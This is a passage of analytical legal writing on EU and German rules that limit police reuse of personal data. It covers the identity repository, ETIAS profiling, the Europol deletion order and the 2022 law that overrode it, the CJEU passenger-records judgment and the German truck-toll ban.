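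The legislators also conceded in the preamble that storing the data together is "a new processing operation" and that using the data to identify people interferes with fundamental rights. They justified the interference by arguing that none of the six systems can achieve its original aims unless it identifies people correctly. They later defended police access to Eurodac in a similar way.

Vavoula replies that the number of data fields is the wrong measure, because combining records produces knowledge that none of the separate systems held. Officials then use that knowledge for purposes the original laws did not always mention. Detecting identity fraud, for example, was an aim of the visa and Entry/Exit laws but not of the Eurodac law. She predicted in 2020 that legislators would have to amend Eurodac's purposes to fit the technical link, and in 2024 they added identification through the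 repository.

She also regards the repository and the matching service as new databases, although the EU officially calls them "components". In 2010 the Commission itself warned that a single overarching EU information system would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction" of people's privacy and data protection rights. The repository contains an identity file on almost every foreign visitor or applicant, but it is not quite that system, because much of each record stays in its original database.

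Vavoula goes further and calls the repository unlawful mass surveillance. She relies on CJEU rulings against the blanket storage of phone and internet records covering practically the whole EU population. The comparison is imperfect because communications records show whom people contact and where they go every day, whereas the repository mostly shows who they are. Her argument about purpose is more convincing, and it does not depend on how sensitive each item of data is.

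The assurance about access rights also has a practical weakness, because the search portal can enforce a user's profile but cannot check whether the user should have it. Member states decide which of their authorities qualify, and the EU does not approve the lists. Vavoula reports that Bulgaria designated its State Agency for National Security for Eurodac even though the law then barred intelligence services. Austria simply named "law enforcement authorities".

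### How ETIAS will screen travellers

ETIAS is due to check each application against the other databases and then apply screening rules, which Article 33 of its 2018 founding law defines as an algorithm for profiling. The rules check for combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation that officials associate with a security, irregular migration or epidemic risk. An application either fits a risk indicator or does not, as the law does not provide for a points score.

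A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators based on risks that the Commission defines. The evidence includes Entry/Exit statistics on groups of travellers who overstay or are refused entry unusually often. Data collected to monitor individual stays will therefore help determine how closely officials examine other people with a similar background.

The law prohibits indicators based solely on sex or age, or based at all on characteristics such as race, ethnic origin, religion or political opinion. It allows nationality and city of residence, although together they can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. The central unit must consult a screening board of national representatives. A separate fundamental rights board, which includes the EDPS, reviews the effects.

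If an application matches an indicator, an official in a member state must assess it individually and may not refuse it because of the match alone. A refused applicant can appeal. ETIAS has not started, so no one can yet judge how well this works. Officials who process many flagged applications may treat the flag as a reason in itself to refuse, especially if they cannot see how reliable the indicator has been.

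### Delays and the roadmap to 2030

The regulations entered into force on 11 June 2019, according to the European Commission's *State of play of preparations for the full implementation* (2024). More than seven years later, the project is still unfinished, though the biometric matching service is running. eu-LISA says the service uses AI to make matching faster and more accurate. The EU's AI Act gives such systems extra time to comply.

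Technical problems have so far held back the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS more than any legal safeguard has. The Entry/Exit System was due to operate fully across the Schengen area from 10 April 2026, but by September officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely (Liang, 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*). Technical failures in that system also led the EU to postpone ETIAS indefinitely in August (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). In October ETIAS still had no launch date, and Rowland (2026, *ETIAS*) considered a start before the end of the year unlikely.

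In November 2025 eu-LISA's management board adopted a roadmap that includes facial recognition for Eurodac and the Schengen Information System, though there is no date yet for adding it to the Schengen system. Member states are to bring a revised visa database into operation by the first quarter of 2030, under a separate timetable that ministers approved in December 2025. The database will add long-stay visas and residence permits, and will automatically compare every application with the other five systems and Europol's data. Officials in the state handling the application will review any match by hand.

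### Facial searches under Prüm II

The six systems are central databases, whereas the Prüm rules connect the police databases of individual countries. They already let police compare fingerprints with other member states' files, which was one of the steps in the old cascade. A newer regulation, Prüm II, adds facial images and sends searches through a central router.

From mid-2027, police should be able to compare a suspect's photograph with facial images held by other countries. The reply will first show only whether a match exists, and police must then request the underlying information. This procedure resembles the one in Article 22, but the files belong to national police forces, and their contents depend on national law. A facial image that a country's police stored for one reason could become searchable across much of Europe. The plan also connects the router to the shared biometric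 matching service, which would link the national and central networks more closely.

Countries outside the EU can join the exchange, as the United Kingdom did after Brexit, and EU candidate countries may follow. A partner's government could later change for the worse. The Dutch government wants EU police data deals with outside countries to end after a "regime change", according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). Ending a deal would stop future exchanges but could not retrieve data already sent.

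### The US demand for biometric data

In February 2022 the United States announced a new condition for its Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of participating countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa. Each country must enter into an Enhanced Border Security Partnership with the Department of Homeland Security. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), the partnership would give the department access to national biometric records for immigration screening and vetting. The United States expects the partnerships to be operating by 31 December 2026 and will then assess whether each country has complied.

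On 16 December 2025 the EU Council authorised talks with the United States on a framework agreement (Riehle, 2026, *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*). According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, the framework would set general conditions, and each member state would then make its own arrangement identifying the databases involved. The exchange is meant to be reciprocal, so European authorities could also query American data.

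Informat.ro's *The Council gives the green light to EU–US negotiations* reports that the negotiating mandate excludes the EU's own large-scale systems. Eurodac and the identity repository would therefore stay closed to American searches. But national databases can hold data on the same people. Germany's federal police file, INPOL, contains nearly 8 million photographs of 5.4 million people, many of them asylum seekers, and could be covered by a German arrangement with the US. If it were, the strict limits on sending Eurodac data abroad would not protect the photographs in INPOL.

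In July 2026 some governments still had "substantial concerns" about the scope of the agreement, onward transfers, storage periods and sensitive data, according to an internal Council document described by Biometric Update. EDRi argued in *The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data* that the Commission had largely given in to excessive American demands. A draft published by Statewatch (2026), a civil liberties group, allows exchanges to stop if the United States suspends visa-free travel. This gives European governments some leverage, but it protects visa-free travel more than the people in the databases.

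The necessity test is awkward to apply here. Governments can point to a real benefit for their citizens, but the transfer is needed because of a condition another state has imposed. Governments may also share data about people who have no plans to visit the United States. A system that answered only queries about applicants would be much easier to justify than one that allowed broad searches of police files.

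On 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign and conclude the agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) explains that the Council must decide whether to sign it, then obtain the European Parliament's consent before concluding it. Exchanges would also require the separate national arrangements, so much of the decision about which records American officials can search rests with individual governments.

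## Europol: data ordered deleted, then made lawful to keep

Europol can search several of the databases described above and also has a very large store of its own. National police send it data from their investigations, and its analysts look for people, phone numbers and bank accounts that connect cases in different countries. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data that Europol had not sorted as the law required. Less than six months later, a new law let Europol keep much of that data.

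### What Europol could hold

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016) let Europol analyse personal data only about certain groups of people:

- people suspected or convicted of a crime that Europol deals with
- people whom police have reasonable grounds to expect to commit one
- victims
- witnesses
- contacts and associates of suspects
- people who can provide information about a crime.

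These groups are broad enough that Europol could lawfully hold data on someone who merely knew a suspect. But somebody first had to decide which group the person belonged to, a step called data subject categorisation. The group also determined which details Europol could store, so it could keep more about a suspect than about a victim.

This works well if police send a file on a named person, but badly if they send a complete copy of a seized phone or server. A drug dealer's phone may contain the numbers of two suppliers and several hundred other people, including a dentist and a child's football coach. *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022) explains that the largest datasets were not categorised, mainly because of their size. The 2016 Regulation gave Europol up to six months to work out whether incoming data were relevant to its tasks, but Europol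 kept many large datasets for longer without sorting them.

### The deletion order

Europol disclosed the problem to the EDPS, which opened an inquiry in April 2019, according to the FAQ published with the EDPS's order (EDPS, 2022). In September 2020, the EDPS issued an admonishment, a formal reprimand that did not require Europol to delete data. Europol then took some measures but did not comply with the request to set a time limit for sorting the data, according to an EDPS press release (EDPS, 2022).

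The order followed on 3 January 2022. Europol had six months to sort any new dataset and had to erase whatever it had not sorted by then. It had a year to do the same for data it already held.

The EDPS said the data concerned people with "no established link" to a criminal activity. This means nobody had established whether there was a link, so some of the people may well have been criminals. The Dutch site Privacy-Web overstated the order when it reported that Europol had to delete data on everyone who was not a suspect. Europol could keep data on victims, witnesses and contacts once it had identified them as such.

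Privacy-Web also cites an estimate by the Guardian that Europol's database contained at least four petabytes, or four million gigabytes. That figure covers the whole database, and the unsorted part was smaller. It is a poor measure of how many people were affected, because one hour of video takes up more space than thousands of contact lists.

### The police case for keeping the data

Europol objected that the order would make it harder to examine large, complex datasets for national police forces, according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Ylva Johansson, then EU home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge".

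The best example in favour of keeping data longer is EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised criminals. French and Dutch police broke into it in 2020 and shared millions of messages through Europol. By June 2023, investigations based on those messages had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide. Many of these investigations took far longer than six months, because analysts had to work out who was behind each username and what the messages meant.

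There is also a good practical argument for letting Europol keep the data. A name that seems irrelevant in a French drugs case may turn out a year later to belong to a suspect in a Swedish murder. If Europol has deleted it, nobody will make the connection. National police may also be allowed to keep the same dataset in their own case file until the trial ends, so it can seem odd that the agency helping them has to delete its copy.

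EncroChat shows that police can use large datasets to solve serious crimes. It is weaker evidence for keeping data on people whom nobody has linked to a crime, because most of those arrested had used the service or dealt with people who did. The dispute was about how long Europol could take to sort large datasets, which the EDPS had not banned. The most useful evidence would have been the number of cases that depended on records Europol could not sort in six months.

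### The law of June 2022

The Commission had proposed a reform of Europol in December 2020, three months after the admonishment, and legislators were still negotiating it when the order arrived. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then suggested a new Article 74a. A paper by the Council of the EU (2022) states that the article was meant to clarify the position of data Europol already held, particularly in light of the EDPS decision.

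The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) took effect on 28 June 2022, five days before the first six-month deadline could have expired. It replaced the limits in the order with much looser ones:

| | EDPS order | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to sort new data** | Six months | 18 months, or up to three years in justified cases |
| **New data that Europol cannot sort** | Delete | May keep if needed to support a specific ongoing investigation |
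| **Data received earlier** | Sort or delete within a year | May keep under Articles 74a and 74b |

Article 74a applies to old data that Europol needed for an ongoing investigation. The authority that had sent the data, usually a national police force, had three months to confirm that it could lawfully use the data in that investigation and to ask for Europol's continued support. Europol also had to conclude that it could not help without the unsorted data. Europol could then keep the data for as long as it supported the case. *General Court* (Wahl, 2023) describes this as letting member states authorise the processing retroactively.

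Article 74b gave Europol more time to sort its other old data, up to three years from the day it received them. Europol still had to delete old data that met neither set of conditions. But the law moved much of the decision about what to keep from the supervisor to Europol itself and the police forces that had supplied the data.

In June 2022 the EDPS (2022) criticised the amended law for weakening data protection supervision. The change fits Naarttijärvi's idea of a safeguard rollback, because Europol's task of supporting investigations stayed the same while the limits on whose data it could use became weaker. Unusually, legislators changed the law after Europol had already adopted the practice and the supervisor had found a breach. In the Eurodac case, they changed the law before police began their searches.

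### Four years in court

On 16 September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU courts to annul Articles 74a and 74b. It argued that they "seriously undermine legal certainty for individuals' personal data" and threatened its independence, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. The argument about independence is worth taking seriously because, if legislators can cancel an order before it takes effect, an agency that has broken the rules has good reason to lobby for new ones instead of complying.

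The Parliament and Council could reply that they make the law and a supervisor only applies it. This is a strong argument for changing the rules on future data, but a weaker one for old data, because the people concerned had been entitled to have that data deleted.

The courts never decided between these arguments. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge an EU law without showing that it affects them. Most others, including the EDPS, must show that it concerns them directly. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the EDPS's case in September 2023 because the two articles he challenged did "not directly affect his legal situation", according to the CJEU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023).

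The EDPS appealed to the CJEU (*Case C-698/23 P*). It relied on a 1990 judgment that had let the European Parliament sue to protect its own powers, although the treaty then gave it no such right. In May 2025 the Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the court, supported the EDPS's right to bring the case (summarised in Riehle's *AG*).

The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026 (CDE Universitat de València, 2026). Baldari (2026) reports in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* that the court said the EDPS is not a "constitutional body" of the Union. In the court's view, the EDPS had also formally lost none of its powers, according to Alexandersson (2026) in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a post on a Swedish digital rights site. Alexandersson objects that this misses the point, since the complaint was that the law had made an existing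 decision useless.

The court did not examine whether the two articles comply with the Charter, so its judgment does not establish that they are lawful. The institutions that could have challenged them most easily had written or proposed them, and the two-month deadline for such a challenge passed long ago. A person whose data Europol kept could still raise the issue in their own case, but they would first have to discover that they were in the data, which is hard if even Europol has not worked out who they are.

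### Training algorithms on police data

The 2022 law also gave Europol a new power to use the personal data it holds in research and innovation projects, including to train, test and validate algorithms. This is a secondary use, since a witness's statement in a fraud case can now help build a tool unrelated to that case. Some German police laws contain similar powers.

Article 33a sets the conditions:

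- **Approval.** Europol's executive director must authorise each project in advance, after consulting the agency's data protection and fundamental rights officers.
- **Need.** The use of personal data must be strictly required for the project. Sensitive data, such as biometric data, need extra safeguards.
- **Risk assessment.** Europol must assess the risks to people's rights, including bias in the training data and in the results.
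- **Separation.** Staff must copy the data into an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter, and may not transfer them elsewhere.
- **No direct consequences.** Europol may not use the processing to take measures or decisions affecting the people in the data.
- **Deletion.** Europol must erase the copied data when the project ends or their storage period expires.
- **Records.** It must document how it trained and tested the algorithms, and why it did so in that way.

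Europol must also inform the EDPS before a project starts, but it does not need the EDPS's permission under this article, so the main decision stays inside the agency.

The conditions protect the people in the training data better than they protect the people on whom police later use the tool. The ban on decisions covers the research project, but such projects usually aim to produce something investigators can use. Similarly, Europol has to erase the copied data, but the trained model remains and may still contain patterns or even details learned from that data.

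Europol's earlier work already gave reason to doubt that internal checks would be enough. It had developed machine-learning models with EncroChat messages in 2020 and 2021, before it had this explicit power. EDPS inspectors who examined the work found that Europol had not properly considered the risks of bias and inaccurate results. Article 33a now requires Europol to assess those risks.

### The 2026 proposal

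In late 2025 the EU adopted a narrow law that strengthened Europol's work against migrant smuggling. The Commission's proposal of 24 June 2026 is much broader and would replace Europol's legal framework. It would also double the agency's staff, according to *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Europol would be able to process more data before anyone had established that the people concerned were linked to crime. National police would send it relevant information through automated systems and work with it in a shared cloud environment, the Police Shared Data Space. The agency would also get a larger role in the Prüm network and more scope to use machine learning and work with technology companies. In *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*, Alexandersson (2026) describes the change as a move from collecting data on people with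 a known link to crime towards analysing large amounts of data to find such links.

That is a fair description of function creep in Koops's sense, because each element looks like an extension of Europol's existing work, but together they would change what the database is for. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) warns that Europol could go "fishing" for data on people unconnected to any investigation. The 2022 law already gives Europol up to three years to sort what it receives, so Statewatch overstates the change when it presents the current system as one in which Europol may not collect first and filter later.

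The Commission argues that cross-border investigations need faster data sharing and better analysis, and that automation would free police from administrative work. It describes some existing safeguards as "administrative burdens". Some probably are, since typing the same record into two systems protects nobody. But the effort of categorising people is part of the protection, because an official has to decide why a person should be in a police database at all.

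Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, a legal analysis from Ghent University, criticises the Commission for proposing to extend Europol's powers without fixing known weaknesses in the agency's accountability. The proposal would also allow Europol to take part in research projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, so it could help fund and develop policing tools as well as use them. Statewatch says the 2022 law forbids Europol from taking part in such projects.

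The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal. Meanwhile, Europol faces new allegations about its current systems. In May 2026, former officials told journalists that it had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network, where data protection requirements did not apply in practice. The campaign group Front-LEX then asked the EDPS to ban processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). In November, *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reported that the EDPS had opened a new investigation into Europol's handling of sensitive personal information.

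The EDPS can still order Europol to delete data if it finds another breach. But if legislators again changed the law to let Europol keep the data, the November judgment would probably prevent the EDPS from challenging the new law in court, unless that law also reduced the EDPS's own powers.

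## Air passenger records: a court narrows the permitted uses

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, got further with air passenger records than the EDPS did with Europol's data, because it started in a national court. In 2017 it challenged Belgium's passenger data law in the country's Constitutional Court, which later referred ten questions to the CJEU. On 21 June 2022 the CJEU ruled that the EU's passenger data system could continue, but it greatly restricted what governments may do with the data.

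### What airlines hand over

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, lists 19 types of data that airlines must pass to the state. They include the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat, baggage, travel companions and the history of changes to the booking.

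Airlines already collected passenger records for their own commercial purposes, according to the directive's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor. Police use is therefore a secondary use, though legislators adopted it openly and for limited purposes. Most of the details in these records mean little individually, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), together they can reveal a person's relationships, finances, diet or state of health.

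The system works in four steps:

1. For every flight between the EU and a country outside it, the airline sends the records to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state where the plane takes off or lands.
2. Software compares the records with databases and with preset risk criteria.
3. An official reviews each hit by hand and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority.
4. The unit keeps all the records for five years, so that police can request them in later investigations. After six months it masks the details that identify people, but it can disclose them again if a court or another competent authority approves.

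The risk criteria are meant to find people the police do not yet know. The Commission, quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), describes them as search criteria based on past and current investigations and intelligence. A unit might, for example, look for passengers who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before flying on a route that drug couriers often use.

The directive allows all this only to fight terrorism and serious crime. An offence counts as serious if it carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and is on a list in the directive, which includes human trafficking and murder.

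### How Belgium's law went further

Belgium's law of December 2016 combined the PNR Directive with a 2004 directive on advance passenger information (API), the passport and flight details that airlines send to border guards. The older directive served border control and the fight against illegal immigration. The Belgian law put both kinds of data in one database, let the intelligence services use passenger records in their general monitoring, and gave the border police and the Immigration Office access to the API data.

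The table compares the directive and the Belgian law with the CJEU's interpretation of what the Charter permits.

| | Directive's wording | Belgium's 2016 law | CJEU's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purposes** | Terrorism and serious crime | Adds intelligence work, border control and illegal immigration | Terrorism and serious crime, with at least an indirect link to air travel |
| **Journeys within the EU** | Flights, if a member state chooses | All flights, plus trains and buses | All only during a genuine terrorist threat, otherwise selected routes |
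| **Databases for comparison** | "Relevant" databases | Any available to the participating services | Only those on people or objects that are wanted or under alert |
| **Storage** | Five years | Five years | Six months, or up to five years for passengers who may pose a risk |
| **Prior approval of police requests** | Only after six months | By the Passenger Information Unit itself | By a court or independent body from the start, except in urgent cases |

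### The court's reasons

The CJEU described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance but did not annul the directive. Under a general principle of EU law, judges should interpret a law in a way that complies with the Charter if they can. EDRi regretted this outcome in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). A practical drawback is that the directive's text still contains the five-year retention period, so an official who reads only the text will get the law wrong.

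The court relied mainly on the word "only" in Article 1(2) to limit how the records may be used. The list of purposes is exhaustive, so a member state may not add intelligence work or immigration control. It also may not keep the records in a database that officials can search for other purposes, because of the risk that they will do so. This is a strong form of purpose limitation because a national parliament cannot override it. EU legislators could still add purposes, as they did for Eurodac. However, the court held that fighting crime in general cannot justify such a serious interference with people's rights, which would limit any extension to lesser offences.

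The required link to air travel narrows the purposes further. The link can be direct, as when a smuggler flies with drugs, or indirect, as when a murderer flees by plane. A serious fraud with no connection to flying does not qualify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adds in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that the link must be supported by facts, not just a police officer's hunch.

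The court accepted that a unit needs to keep everyone's records for six months to find suspects it did not already know about. After that, the state must delete a passenger's records if neither the screening nor any later check has pointed to a risk, because nothing then connects the passenger's travel with terrorism or serious crime.

The ruling on prior approval could matter beyond air travel. The court said the body approving a request must be a third party in relation to the authority making it, which ruled out Belgium's unit because police and intelligence officers worked there. According to the European Data Protection Board, an independent officer inside the investigating authority would not be enough either. Eurodac's verifying authority may belong to the same organisation as the investigators, so it would struggle to meet this standard if challenged.

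### The arithmetic of screening for a rare trait

The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were incorrect matches. This proportion applies only to the people flagged, not to all passengers. When a system looks for something very rare, most of the people it flags are usually incorrect matches.

Suppose 10 million people fly, and 100 of them are involved in a crime the system should detect. The system flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other passengers.

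| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Involved in crime** | 90 | 10 |
| **Not involved** | About 10,000 | About 9.99 million |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged passengers is involved in crime, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent passengers. In general, if *p* is the share of passengers involved, *s* the share of those people whom the software finds, and *f* the share of innocent passengers it wrongly flags, then:

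Share of hits that are correct = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, finding more of the guilty hardly helps. If the software found all 100 guilty passengers, it would still flag about 100 innocent people for each of them. Reducing *f* helps much more, but a very large reduction is needed. For one hit in six to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only 450 people, or about one innocent passenger in 22,000.

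The official figure combines comparisons against a list of wanted people with searches based on risk criteria, so it does not show how well the risk criteria perform alone. List comparisons usually go wrong when two people share a name or somebody mistypes a passport number, but risk criteria can be wrong even when every detail in the booking is correct. The remaining sixth may also include innocent people, since a reviewer needs only enough grounds for suspicion to pass someone's data on.

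The court decided that the errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. The court therefore treated human review as essential. Each unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria and regularly adjust the risk criteria to reduce false matches. These safeguards are reasonable if a false match leads only to a quick check of the booking, but less reassuring if the review involves close study of the passenger's travel and finances.

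### Why the court excluded self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" risk criteria. The CJEU held that this rules out self-learning AI that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The court also gave reasons that do not depend on this word. Because AI can be opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. The official reviewing the hit would then have little to check, and a supervisor could not tell whether the screening was lawful. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, since discrimination is hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct the system's reasoning.

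The ruling does not ban all machine learning. A unit could train a model on old cases, have officials approve it, and then use it without further changes. Its criteria would then arguably be pre-determined, much like the fixed risk indicators planned for ETIAS. But the objection about opacity would apply equally to a fixed model that nobody can explain.

Other parts of the judgment make such a model harder to use. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work so that they can decide whether to go to court, though they don't necessarily have to be shown the criteria. The judge must be able to examine both. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point to innocence. Even if they are neutrally worded, they must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion.

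### How far the ruling held

Governments were reluctant to stop collecting passenger records from flights within the EU. After the judgment, the Czech presidency of the Council wrote of "strong operational reasons" for continuing to cover these flights, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. Several countries saw significant disadvantages in covering only selected flights, and the presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the judgment. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported that in November 2022 members of the European Parliament complained that governments were trying to get around the ruling.

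In October 2023 Belgium's Constitutional Court enforced the limits on what air passenger records may be used for. It struck down their use for general intelligence monitoring and immigration control, along with the rules on the combined database, and confirmed the exclusion of self-learning systems (*The Court partially annuals the Law*, 2023). Belgium had no transition period because the CJEU had ruled out keeping the unlawful provisions in force temporarily. Criminal courts may still have to decide whether to admit evidence obtained under those provisions.

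The Constitutional Court set weaker limits on scale. It let Belgium continue to cover all journeys within the EU because it considered the terrorist threat genuine, citing the country's central location and many international institutions. Belgium's general threat level at the time was two on a scale of four. If that level is enough to justify the measure, a government could keep a supposedly temporary measure for a very long time. The court did require lawmakers to review the law within three years, by October 2026.

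In *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016*, a bill from seven members of the Belgian parliament, Verherstraeten, Rigot and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the same reasoning to storage. They argued that the terrorist threat established a risk for all passengers, so the state could keep everyone's records for five years while the threat lasted. Their argument has some basis, since the CJEU had accepted general storage of communications data during a serious threat to national security. But in the passenger case, the court allowed longer storage only where evidence suggested that "certain passengers" might pose a risk. The European Data Protection Board likewise concludes that national law may not set a general storage period beyond six months. The Board's interpretation is more convincing, because the Belgian argument would bring back the rule the court had rejected.

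Belgium amended its law on 16 May 2024 in response to the two judgments, according to the data protection authority's *Avis n° 107/2025* (2025). But in March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board still found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states. It recommended that governments normally reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months. It also accepted that a small country with few airports might end up covering practically all of them, provided it had assessed each one.

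New EU rules on advance passenger information (API) write part of the judgment into legislation. Regulation 2025/12 covers border checks and Regulation 2025/13 covers terrorism and serious crime, so the two purposes that Belgium had merged now have separate laws. The second regulation sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU, which the European Data Protection Board considers consistent with the ruling. Police use of API data has also become more established, because it now has its own EU regulation. The 2004 directive served border control and merely allowed member states to use the data for law enforcement as well.

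### The Data Retention Directive

The national security exception that the Belgian bill relied on comes from a longer dispute over phone and internet records. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telecoms companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The CJEU declared it invalid in April 2014 because it covered practically everyone, required no link to serious crime and did not adequately limit police access.

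The annulment, unlike the passenger judgment, immediately removed the EU obligation. But it left national retention laws in place, and many governments kept them. In 2016 the court ruled that member states could not require general retention to fight crime either. That case led Sweden to move the approval of metadata requests to prosecutors.

Governments kept arguing that police needed the records, and the court gradually allowed more exceptions. In 2020 it accepted temporary general retention during a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it allowed the retention of internet addresses to identify people suspected even of minor offences such as illegal file sharing, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data. The Commission consulted the public on new EU-wide retention rules in 2025, eleven years after the annulment.

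## German toll records and Covid contact data: bans on police use

Police may still use air passenger records if the crime is serious enough. Germany's truck toll law is stricter and bars police from using toll data even in a murder investigation. In 2020 Singapore and Germany also told people that data from their Covid-19 contact tracing systems would be used only to trace infections, but police sought data from several of these systems. How much they got depended largely on whether the limit was a minister's assurance, a statute or a feature of the software.

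### The truck toll

Germany charges trucks for driving on motorways and other federal roads. Most trucks carry a device that determines their route by satellite and reports it to Toll Collect, the company that runs the system. Gantries over the road photograph vehicles to check that trucks are paying. Cars are photographed too, because the software first has to work out which vehicles owe a toll. The system deletes the images of cars and of trucks that have paid, and keeps the rest so that officials can demand the unpaid tolls.

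Stored toll records can show where a truck and its driver have been. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the operator recorded each truck's number plate, route and toll, and the place and time of payment. Officials checking for unpaid tolls could add a picture of the vehicle and the driver's name. The law normally required immediate deletion but allowed storage for three to six years for purposes such as running the system and checking payments.

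The original bill, the Bundestag's *Autobahnmautgesetz für schwere Nutzfahrzeuge*, allowed toll data to be used only to collect and enforce the toll. In August 2003 thieves stole a container truck that already had a toll device on board, and the local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the toll data. The court interpreted the restriction narrowly, in light of the rules on police access to telecoms records. It issued the order before the toll started in January 2005.

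The federal data protection commissioner then asked for a clearer law. In 2004 parliament added a sentence that rules out any "transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions". The law already specified what the data were for. The new sentence also named the power the Gummersbach court had used and stopped police from relying on a different statute to get round the toll law.

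The extra sentence mattered because Germany's general data protection act let public bodies reuse personal data to prosecute crimes. Without that sentence, a prosecutor could have argued that the general act applied to toll data too. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded that the toll law took precedence because it was more specific and parliament had amended it more recently. The ban is unusual, since legislators elsewhere have mostly used their power to set a database's purposes to give police access, as with Eurodac.

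### Attempts to lift the ban

In 2005 a truck driver used his vehicle to kill someone, and prosecutors were barred from using toll data to investigate him. The ban drew public criticism. Around this time the federal interior minister announced a bill to remove it, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group. The group objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that nobody could use the data for anything else.

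The Wissenschaftliche Dienste argued that, because the state has a constitutional duty to prosecute crime, the ban could be questionable if toll data were the only possible way to solve a killing. They found too little evidence that this was true of the 2005 case. They also doubted that judges could read an exception into such clear wording, so they suggested that parliament consider adopting the exceptions found in general data protection law.

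Allowing police to use toll records only when no other evidence is available is sensible but hard to apply. Detectives rarely know early in an investigation that no other evidence will turn up, and by the time they do, the toll records may be gone. A workable exception would probably have to give police access sooner, which would make it much wider than the case that justified it. Adopting the general exceptions would have widened access even more, because they covered even minor offences.

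Supporters of access had a better example in 2017, when police arrested a truck driver for killing a woman in Endingen, in south-western Germany, after Austrian toll records had helped to identify him. In June that year, politicians debated whether to open the German records to prosecutors. *Mautdaten*, a post on a liberal party website, called the idea a breach of promise and unconstitutional. It also quoted a warning against rushing a change of this size, because fundamental rights were at stake.

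The Austrian records show that toll data can help solve a murder, and defenders of the ban should accept that it can hinder such investigations. The case for a narrow exception is reasonable, but an exception would require a procedure, trained staff and a technical route for sending the data to police. Once these were in place, parliament could widen the list of crimes with a short amendment. Under a total ban, the operator never has to decide whether a particular case is serious enough to justify sharing data.

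### The ban in 2026

The ban appears to have remained in force into 2026. Parliament replaced the original toll act in 2011, and the most recent amendment, the *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), does not change the ban. Most of that amendment took effect on 1 December 2025 and the rest a month later.

The toll system covered by the ban has grown. The toll originally applied to trucks of at least 12 tonnes, but since July 2024 it has applied to most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The 2025 amendment also prepared for a phone app that drivers can use instead of a fitted device. According to the explanatory notes to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), the phone will send status data to the operator every five to ten minutes. Officials checking a truck may obtain a record of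 changes in the app's operating status over up to ten hours, with the time and place of each change. These data are used to check the toll, so collecting them is not function creep, but they would make a future exception to the ban more useful to police.

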